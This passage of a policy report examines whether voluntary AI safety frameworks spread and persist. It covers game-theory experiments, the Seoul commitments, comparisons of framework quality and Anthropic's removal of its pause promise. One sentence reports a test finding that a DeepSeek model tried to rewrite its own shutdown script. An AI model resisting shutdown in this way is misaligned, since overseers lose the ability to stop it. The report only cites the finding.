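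The researchers predicted that players would choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. In a later analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and they tended to choose it more often when they were behind. If developers behave similarly, visible restraint by a rival would help a standard spread, and developers who are behind would be the hardest to keep in it. An exploratory analysis of a simple game is only weak evidence about companies.

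### What happens when the pressure ends

In *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings*, Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011) tested whether cooperation outlasts a subsidy. Players in groups of six could pay 32 units of play money for protection against a loss of 100. Paying removed the direct risk, but a loss could still spread from an unprotected player, so paying was worthwhile only when about four of the other five also paid. The researchers modelled the game on airlines that screen luggage for bombs but can still receive a dangerous bag on transfer from an airline that doesn't screen.

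In each of 25 groups, two players could buy protection at a subsidized price of 10 units during the first 20 rounds. Everyone then played another 20 rounds at full price. When losses depended on chance, players bought protection 79% of the time both during the subsidy and after it ended. When the researchers replaced the gamble with a guaranteed loss of the same average size, the rate fell from 74% during the subsidy to 68% afterward.

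A survey after the game suggested a reason. When losses were certain, 43% of players thought the lower price was the only reason to buy protection, compared with 22% when losses were uncertain. Pressure may therefore last longer if companies come to see a safety practice as protection for themselves. That is mildly encouraging for AI, where the worst losses are uncertain. But when losses were uncertain, groups that began without a subsidy bought protection 71% of the time, so cooperation had little room to fall. Players also could not take business from those who paid for protection.

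A subsidy for two of the six players was enough to move some groups. This fits *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007), which shows that the smallest coalition able to tip everyone else into safe behaviour is also the cheapest. In the example with 20 developers, binding contracts with 12 would be enough, because each of the other eight would then gain 0.25 by joining.

A standard's designers may also be able to create a tipping point. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015), groups of five voted on which of two games to play. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, each contribution cost the contributor 5 and paid 2 to every player, so a player always earned more by not contributing. In the second, only contributors received those payments, so contributing was worthwhile once two others did it, or three in a version where contributing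 cost more.

Every group that chose the game with the tipping point reached full contribution, but only half the groups moved to the more expensive version. Full contribution in that version would have earned each player 8, compared with a possible 10 in the prisoner's dilemma, and many groups kept trying for the 10.

By analogy, a safety standard is more likely to become self-sustaining if it reserves some benefits for companies that implement it, which could include access to shared threat information or test results. Punishing companies that don't adopt it seems less dependable. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking a public good to trade creates, at best, a game with two possible outcomes and no reliable way of reaching the better one.

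*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a proposed standard of evidence for safety research, arguing that laboratories are unlikely to adopt it one by one because the first would be at a disadvantage. It recommends that publication venues start by requiring certain evidence and that funders pay for independent checks. These measures would change the incentives before most laboratories had to decide whether to adopt the standard, though a laboratory that competes purely on capability would still be at a disadvantage from going first.

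### The 25% experiment

People who campaign to change a norm sometimes cite 25% as the share of a population needed to change it. The figure comes from Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't.

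Once everyone in a group was using the same name, the researchers added confederates who insisted on a different one. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, they made up 25% to 31%, and most participants in each group switched. In one comparison, a group that switched had only one more confederate than a group that didn't.

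Earlier estimates of the critical mass ranged from 10% to 40%, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not universal. In their model, the critical mass depends partly on how many past encounters people remember when they choose a name. *Indirect tipping* (2026), a study of conventions among AI agents, also finds that it depends on which two conventions are competing, so a population may resist one alternative but switch easily to another.

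Other differences also make it doubtful that the figure applies to AI developers. The new name took no more money or effort to use than the old one, and nobody could profit from other people's use of it. The confederates followed instructions and never gave up, whereas a developer's board can change its mind when a policy starts to cost money. All participants had the same influence, which is clearly untrue of AI companies.

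For the twenty Seoul signers, 25% would be five companies. In the example with a tipping point, the critical mass was 13 companies (65%) without pressure and seven with it. In the example where racing is advantageous, no percentage is enough. Twelve of the twenty signers have published frameworks, well above 25%, but we can't infer from that share whether they would keep them if the pressure ended.

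### A test for self-sustaining adoption

From here on, a voluntary safety standard counts as self-sustaining if it meets four conditions. These conditions are original to this report but draw on the models above.

1. Newcomers join without anyone pushing them.
2. Few adopters leave or weaken their policies when outside pressure lifts or a leading company retreats.
3. Staying out costs a developer more than joining.
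4. Late adopters implement the substance of the standard.

Growth in the number of adopters isn't enough to make a standard self-sustaining. The second condition matters because, in the example with a tipping point, adoption by ten developers looked like a success until the pressure ended. In the example where developers gain from racing, nine join freely and stay, but the standard fails the third condition because the other eleven are better off outside.

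For adoption to sustain itself, companies that stay out must face a disadvantage that would remain after the campaign ends, such as lost customers, higher insurance premiums or difficulty in hiring. A fine doesn't count, because it would disappear if the government repealed the law.

The fourth condition is needed because adoption is all or nothing in the formulas, but a real developer can stop at signing or publishing and avoid most of the cost.

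If governments have never stopped pressing companies to adopt a standard, and no leading company has backed away from it, nobody can yet tell whether the standard meets the second condition, even if it is popular.

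## Frontier safety frameworks from one company to twelve

One company had a frontier safety framework in September 2023, and twelve had one by December 2025. That is quick for a standard that can stop its adopter from launching a product. How much we can learn from this about self-sustaining adoption depends on why the other eleven companies published frameworks and what those frameworks contain.

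### Sixteen signatures and a deadline

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before Britain and South Korea opened the AI Seoul Summit. None of the three companies had promised a government that it would publish by a particular date.

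The summit set a deadline. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen companies that accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now also called Z.ai).

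The text in AGORA contains eight numbered promises, and the most demanding ones are about risk thresholds. Each company promised to state what level of risk it would find intolerable, explain how it chose that level and give specific examples. If it couldn't keep a model's risk below the threshold, it would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model at all. Frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

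Thirteen of the sixteen companies still had to write a framework. Naver published its framework in mid-2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the summit, although xAI's was a draft. The other six missed the deadline, and in December 2025 METR listed none of them as having a framework for severe risks. One of the six was Inflection, whose co-founder Reid Hoffman had told the UK government that he looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France.

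Four more companies joined the commitments later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK government's page records an addition to the list of signers on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began. Magic had already published a policy in mid-2024, and Nvidia published one in early 2025. 01.AI and MiniMax had published nothing by December 2025. With Magic and Nvidia included, METR counts twelve companies with published policies among the twenty signers.

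The thirteenth framework came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which never signed. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the policy on severe risks that the company published on 3 December 2026. Nobody appears to have made a full count since METR's, so thirteen is a minimum.

### Did peers or governments drive the rise?

Moore's model predicts a long pause after roughly the third of twenty adopters, but none occurred. Naver and Magic published within a few months of Google DeepMind, and the gap after them lasted only about half a year. A longer pause began in early 2025, when 60% of the signers had published. That is far later in adoption than Moore's 16%, and later than most of the slumps in household product sales.

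The timing suggests that governments prompted companies to publish. Six of the thirteen companies that owed a framework published it in the month it was due. In November 2024, AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, had also organised a conference near San Francisco where signers could work through the difficulties of writing one. After the Paris summit, almost no companies published a first framework, although eight signers still had not done so. Like people opening umbrellas in the same shower, to use Granovetter's terms, the companies seem to have responded to a shared cause more than they copied one another.

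Peer influence is a more plausible explanation for the earliest adoptions. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Magic published before its name appeared on the official list of signers. But Google DeepMind, the third adopter, published just before the Seoul summit, which suggests that the summit may have influenced even an early adopter.

The frameworks' contents don't show whether companies influenced one another. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that developers' frameworks address a similar group of risks, often weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI autonomy. That similarity could come from companies reading each other's policies, working from the same government text, or getting help from the same outside experts. The research nonprofit SaferAI, for example, helped G42 write its framework.

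Voluntary adoption is harder to measure after 2025. California and the European Union now legally require the largest developers to have frontier safety frameworks, so a company may publish or revise one simply to comply.

### Twelve out of how many?

The 60% figure is a share of the companies that had promised to publish, so it partly measures whether companies keep their promises. Those companies include IBM and Samsung, which few people would place at the frontier, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

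The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, uses a stricter list in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It selected nine developers, mainly for the capability of their models. As of June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published one, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither.

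China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) names nine leading Chinese developers. Two of them, Z.ai and MiniMax, are already among the twenty signers. Adding the other seven (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun and Tencent) gives a wider count of 27 companies.

| Companies counted | Published by December 2025 | Published by December 2026 |
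|---|---|---|
| Twenty Seoul signers | 12 (60%) | At least 12 (60%) |
| Nine developers in the *AI Safety Index* | 5 (56%) | At least 6 (67%) |
| Chinese developers in the index | 0 of 3 | At least 1 of 3 |
| Signers plus seven other Chinese developers | 12 of 27 (44%) | At least 13 of 27 (48%) |

Every group except the three Chinese companies on their own is far past 16%, and most are near or beyond the 50% that marks the end of Rogers's early majority. The clearest division is geographical. At mid-2026, all five companies in the index that had published a framework were American, while its three Chinese developers and one European developer had not. This split could come from two markets with little communication between them, as in the two-group sales model, or equally from different governments asking for different things.

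### China's own commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments under the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close government ties. The signers included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised, among other things, to create safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about how their systems work. A company could do all of that without publishing a framework or naming a level of risk at which it would stop.

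There is little public evidence that testing followed. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that the nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review. It could find published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), and only nine had results at or before launch. These figures are limited evidence of whether the companies kept their commitments, because the review starts almost four years before anyone signed and companies may have tested in private.

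Chinese AI companies' safety practices changed noticeably in late 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent released an 81-page account of its Hy4 model with independent tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model, and Z.ai released its latest model in stages after security reviews. Thorbecke attributes the change partly to the debate abroad and partly to pressure at home, where officials had announced plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle. It is therefore hard to count these steps as adoption that happened without pressure.

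DeepSeek's policy is the closest Chinese counterpart to the American frameworks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will sort each new model into one of three tiers, separately for each kind of risk:

1. A model less capable than the strongest open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) can go out once it passes the applicable safety tests.
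2. A model that matches or beats that open-weight model needs further analysis, safeguards and approval.
3. If a model also reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek will publish its weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

DeepSeek will test downloadable models without the filters that protect its own website, because those filters aren't included with the weights. An internal ethics committee of at least seven people must approve open releases in the top two tiers, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026).

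DeepSeek partly fits Moore's prediction that cautious adopters look to companies like themselves. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to risk categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so it had a domestic example to follow. But Concordia is a Beijing social enterprise that promotes AI safety, so its role is closer to METR's than to that of a competitor with experience to share. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. DeepSeek may have been responding to that result as much as to anyone's example.

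### What the twelve policies contain

METR compared the twelve policies on nine elements. All twelve cover safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and updates to the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often to test, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven cover full capability elicitation, which means testing hard enough to avoid underestimating what a model can do.

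All twelve companies had accepted the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control. Yet METR found no conditions for halting development in the policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, and none for halting deployment in those of Cohere, Magic and Nvidia. Securing model weights is also expensive, but nearly all the policies include it, perhaps because it also protects the company's own property, whereas a halt mostly protects other people.

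*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses the policies in more detail, using 65 weighted criteria. Its researchers, all from SaferAI, based the criteria on risk-management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A policy could score from 0% for not mentioning a criterion to 100% for exemplary treatment, and a phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

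The median score was 18%. The next table lists each company's score, the date of its first framework, and how many of METR's nine elements its policy contains.

| Company | First framework | METR's elements | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 9 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 9 | 20% |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | 5 | 10% |
| Magic | Mid-2024 | 7 | 11% |
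| G42 | February 2025 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | February 2025 | 9 | 21% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 6 | 16% |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 4 | 8% |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 | 5 | 16% |

The first three adopters average 29%, and the nine that followed average 16%. So the standard weakened as it spread, though unevenly. G42 and Meta published at the deadline and still scored above Google DeepMind, while the two companies that published in mid-2024 scored near the bottom.

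Some of the scores are low because the researchers deliberately held a young industry to the standards of industries that have managed severe risks for decades. A more achievable target is 54%, the score a company could get by copying its peers' best provisions.

The shortfall from that target is largest in governance, where the best provisions combined would score 75% and the median is 20%. Other industries have long had executive risk officers and internal audits, and an AI company doesn't need a scientific advance to introduce them. Anthropic's policy describes in detail a role close to that of a risk officer. But the median score for having such an officer is zero, and seven of the twelve policies score zero on internal audit. If the main obstacle were a lack of trusted examples, as Moore's explanation suggests, these provisions should have been among the first to spread. I put more weight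 on a simpler explanation, that companies are reluctant to create an office that could block a launch.

SaferAI scored documents, so a company with careful practices and a thin policy would score too low. A company could also score too high if its practices fall short of its policy. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 dropped them. xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. xAI also released Grok 4 without the usual model report, despite a commitment to share evaluation results.

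### Is there one standard to adopt?

Two developers with safety frameworks have not necessarily adopted the same standard. Anthropic pioneered these frameworks, but its policy has gone through nine versions, according to METR, so even a company that wanted to copy it would have to choose a version.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds at which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI require stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm the model is likely to cause. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's higher "Critical" threshold has no equivalent at the other two companies, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's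 policy has no cyber threshold at all.

The researchers propose translating such rules into a common unit, expected yearly harm. For each route of attack, they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

- N is the number of attempts per year.
- P is the probability that an attempt succeeds.
- h is the average harm from a successful attempt.

As an invented example, 1,000 attempts with a 2% chance of success and $5 million of damage each would cause $100 million of expected harm. If an AI model raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the chance of success to 3%, the total would be

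1,500 × 0.03 × $5 million = $225 million.

The model's contribution is the difference, $125 million. The researchers then adjust for how a company releases the model. Access through a public interface counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and open weights can count as more because users can remove the safeguards. Regulators or companies could set a common minimum in dollars, and each company could still adopt a stricter limit.

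The method works better for some risks than for others. Anterola and colleagues think a shared cyber threshold is feasible at about the level of OpenAI's "High", but the numbers behind it are rough. The estimate they use for annual global cybercrime damage runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number. For AI that automates AI research, they propose watching for a break in the overall rate of AI progress, which would cover all three companies' existing language.

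So the frameworks share an outline but no common point at which a company must act. DeepSeek's policy adds another kind of threshold, which moves whenever another developer releases a stronger model. An outsider who counts the companies with frameworks still can't tell whether any two of them would stop at the same point.

### Did the frameworks cross the gap?

The case that the frameworks crossed the chasm rests on which companies adopted them. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are large commercial companies, much closer to Moore's pragmatists than to his visionaries. These companies and others also adopted more than the paperwork. Six of the twelve policies contain all nine of METR's elements, and three of those six come from companies that published at the Paris deadline. Meta also told the Future of Life Institute that it had implemented most of the specific measures in its framework. Of the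 nine developers, only Anthropic made a similar claim.

I still think many more companies published a safety framework than wrote a substantive one. In the institute's July 2026 grades for safety frameworks, xAI received a D with a published framework, and Z.ai received a D− without one. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that linked a crossed threshold to a decision about release. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause, so even the strongest frameworks had become less strict about what could be their most burdensome commitment.

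So far, the frameworks also do badly on two conditions of the test for self-sustaining adoption. Most newcomers adopted them on a government's schedule, with Magic as the clearest exception. Companies without one also seem to have suffered very little. Sixteen months after the Paris deadline, Mistral and Z.ai had still not published the frameworks they had promised, and the most visible penalty was a poor grade from a nonprofit.

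## How the first adopters tied their commitments to their rivals

The chasm model assumes that adopters keep what they adopt, but a developer can rewrite its own safety framework whenever its leaders agree. Anthropic has revised its framework eight times. In February 2026 it removed the most demanding promise in the original, which was to pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

### The promise to pause

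Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still included the promise in its executive summary, which said that Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

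The 2023 text of Anthropic's policy already let the company loosen its restrictions, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. A footnote in version 2.0 added a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

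| Version | Took effect | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full assessments at six-month instead of three-month intervals; a reasoned case for safety replaces preset tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI that does AI research instead of one; no more promise to define each level's tests one level ahead |
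| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Full rewrite: no unilateral commitment to pause; new reports and public goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; explicit freedom to pause by choice |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's trustees can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
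| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI-research threshold revised again; fewer employees see fully unredacted reports |

The revisions of 2024 and 2025 did not change the pause commitment and mostly adjusted rules that had proved awkward. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted to several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and gave itself more time between rounds.

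Version 2.2 looks more suspicious, because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. Anthropic said that the relevant biological and chemical threats came from large numbers of people misusing a poorly guarded model, and that theft by an employee would barely affect that risk.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy split the old commitments into two lists. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, and the other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the most recent version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

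The lists differ most for AI that could automate the work of a top research team. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. At that level, Anthropic itself promises to run ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models' alignment and publish the findings, but it does not promise that this work will be enough to support such an argument.

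An appendix then sets out when Anthropic will still hold back a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already had an appendix on competitors, but the table uses the July wording.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while the lead lasts |
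| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific | No |

The last row, which is not in the appendix, covers the case the other three leave out. Free riding would hurt Anthropic most in that case. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

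In exchange, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and whether the benefits justify it. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". An outside expert must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version.

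One of the new rules applies when Anthropic decides to go ahead with a dangerous model largely because other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board, must both approve the decision. The Risk Report must also compare competitors' safeguards with Anthropic's and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation.

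### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) listed several successes when it announced the rewrite. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, that its staff had built better filters against weapons-related requests because they needed to meet ASL-3, and that the ASL-3 safeguards as a whole had proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

It also gave three reasons why the old structure would not work at higher levels:

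- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial left the question open, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt other companies and governments to act. Instead, politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and progress on safety was "not something that is happening organically".
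- **Requirements beyond one company's reach.** RAND, an American research institute, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

In the new policy's introduction, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research. This resembles the example in which each company's restraint makes racing more profitable for the rest. Anthropic removed the promise in anticipation of reckless rivals, though it concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

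### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had tied its safeguards to those of its rivals. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

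The clause resembles Anthropic's footnote of October 2024, and both include a public acknowledgement. OpenAI may have borrowed the clause from Anthropic. If it did, escape clauses can spread between companies as safety thresholds do.

Under OpenAI's last condition, the minimum level of protection depends on the least careful company. Suppose protection is scored from 0 to 10, four companies are at 8, and a fifth releases a dangerous model at 3. If all four have OpenAI's clause, each may drop to 4, provided it judges that the drop adds little to the overall risk. The risk requirement could do a lot to prevent these drops, but each company would be applying it to itself.

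Google DeepMind had made a looser statement in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, because they lose much of their value to society unless every developer of similarly dangerous models uses them. The company said its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. The passage sets no minimum safeguards and does not require the company to announce a change.

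In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic began with a threshold of zero, since it promised to pause regardless of what anyone else did. Its threshold for a promised delay is now every competitor at the frontier, unless it has a clear lead. That group is much smaller than the twenty Seoul signers, but one careless competitor is enough to cancel the commitment. Like the teenagers at Moore's school dance, several developers with the same clause could all end up waiting for one another.

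The clause for a company with a clear lead would break that deadlock if it applied often, but Dario Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### The November 2026 statement

Anthropic's critics have a simpler explanation, which is that the company uses safety as a brand. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says it does so "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges", and declares that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the public statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *AISN #86*, the centre's own newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) put the number of signatories at more than 1,000.

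Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the centre's specific complaint about the pledges is that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The centre also accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, and of presenting AI that improves itself as a danger to the public and an advantage to investors. The signers include both people who want AI built as fast as possible and people who want it stopped, so they can hardly agree on what Anthropic's policy should contain.

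The complaint about the pause is accurate, but "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic published the new text with a long explanation of why the old one had failed. However, the word "pause" does not appear in the announcement, and a reader could finish it without learning that the central promise was gone.

The policy's name also remained useful to Anthropic. In September 2026, after a departing researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives", it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as part of its defence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out when to slow development, which by then was true only in the limited cases in the appendix.

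Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's side of the argument on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges "many mistakes" but maintains that the company's record supports its strategy of setting an example for others to match. He thinks the example spreads through hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice.

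If that is right, staying out of a safety standard makes hiring harder, and would continue to do so after any campaign ended. But the claim is an anecdote from an interested party, and visible practices are the most likely to benefit from this effect.

Amodei also announced an actual delay in the same essay, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

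### Too few companies, or a bad design?

Anthropic may have given up the promise because too few rivals had made a similar one, so pausing had not reached critical mass. Or the promise may have been badly designed and would have needed replacing whatever rivals did.

If critical mass was the problem, Anthropic should have kept the safeguards it could maintain alone, dropped those that rivals could exploit, and offered to restore them once others joined. It did roughly that. It kept the ASL-3 protections and added reports that don't stop it from selling anything. It replaced the unconditional pause with one that applies if all its close competitors have strong safeguards.

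The main difficulty for this explanation is that adoption was growing. Anthropic made the promise as the only adopter and withdrew it after eleven other signers of the Seoul commitments had published frameworks. The explanation works only if what mattered was how many companies would really stop. Some of the published policies had no conditions for halting development, and nobody had seen a rival accept the losses from a long pause. Publishing frameworks could therefore have reached critical mass even though too few companies were willing to pause.

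The design explanation has good evidence too, especially from before 2026. Anthropic changed its testing intervals, its safety margins and its definitions several times, for reasons unrelated to rivals. It never fully defined the higher safety levels. It has also reworked the threshold for automated AI research twice since the rewrite, and admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

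Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that Anthropic's policies have given too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from today's chatbots. Her criticism may be a good reason to want a different policy, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the pause and kept its focus on catastrophes.

Unclear thresholds don't explain why Anthropic tied its commitments to its rivals. Anthropic writes that when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It could have kept doing that. Poor measurement did make it harder to persuade others to act, and so harder for the standard to reach critical mass.

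If no company can yet meet the security requirement of keeping out the best state hackers, a promise to pause until it can is a promise to stop indefinitely. Restraint by rivals would reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping, but it would not make the security achievable. That part of the policy needed governments, however many companies adopted it.

Bad design therefore explains most of the revisions to tests and thresholds, while critical mass better explains the changes to the pause commitment. It is unclear whether pausing has a critical mass. A conditional pause is useful only if developers who have all adopted strong safeguards would rather keep them than drop them, and Anthropic's clause has not yet been tested in that situation. Even then, the company would need "strong evidence" about its competitors' safeguards, and it admits that it will often lack this information.

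Some of Anthropic's later behaviour supports its account. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, unilaterally committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but left limits on the speed of AI progress to coordination between companies and governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, but notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Favourable responses don't bind a company to anything, and they are not the evidence about safeguards that Anthropic's clause requires.

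The November delay is evidence for the opposite view, since Anthropic held back without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading and a six-week delay are weak evidence about what a long pause would cost, and the decision came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. Still, it suggests that a short pause may cost less than the argument for removing the promise implied.

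### A leader that weakens its own standard

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy gives cautious developers more reason than usual to listen to an enthusiast, because the most experienced enthusiast is reporting a problem. After running the policy for more than two years, Anthropic found the middle level manageable but concluded that one company might not be able to meet the higher levels. A competitor that had hesitated to promise a pause could reasonably take this as confirmation of its doubts.

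In March, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* had warned of a worse possibility, a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development and so encourage further loosening. This would be Granovetter's reverse bandwagon, except that each company would keep its framework and make it less demanding instead of leaving.

The dates don't show that Anthropic started such a cycle. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a broad retreat by July 2026, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their clauses about rivals well before Anthropic's rewrite. All three companies may have been responding to the same competition and the same lack of government pressure.

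This is relevant to the second condition for self-sustaining adoption, that few adopters weaken their policies when outside pressure lifts or a leader retreats. Anthropic says political pressure for safety had eased before it rewrote its policy, and the rewrite dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic still publishes a framework and now discloses more than it did in 2023, though the new legal requirements may explain part of that.

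## The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026

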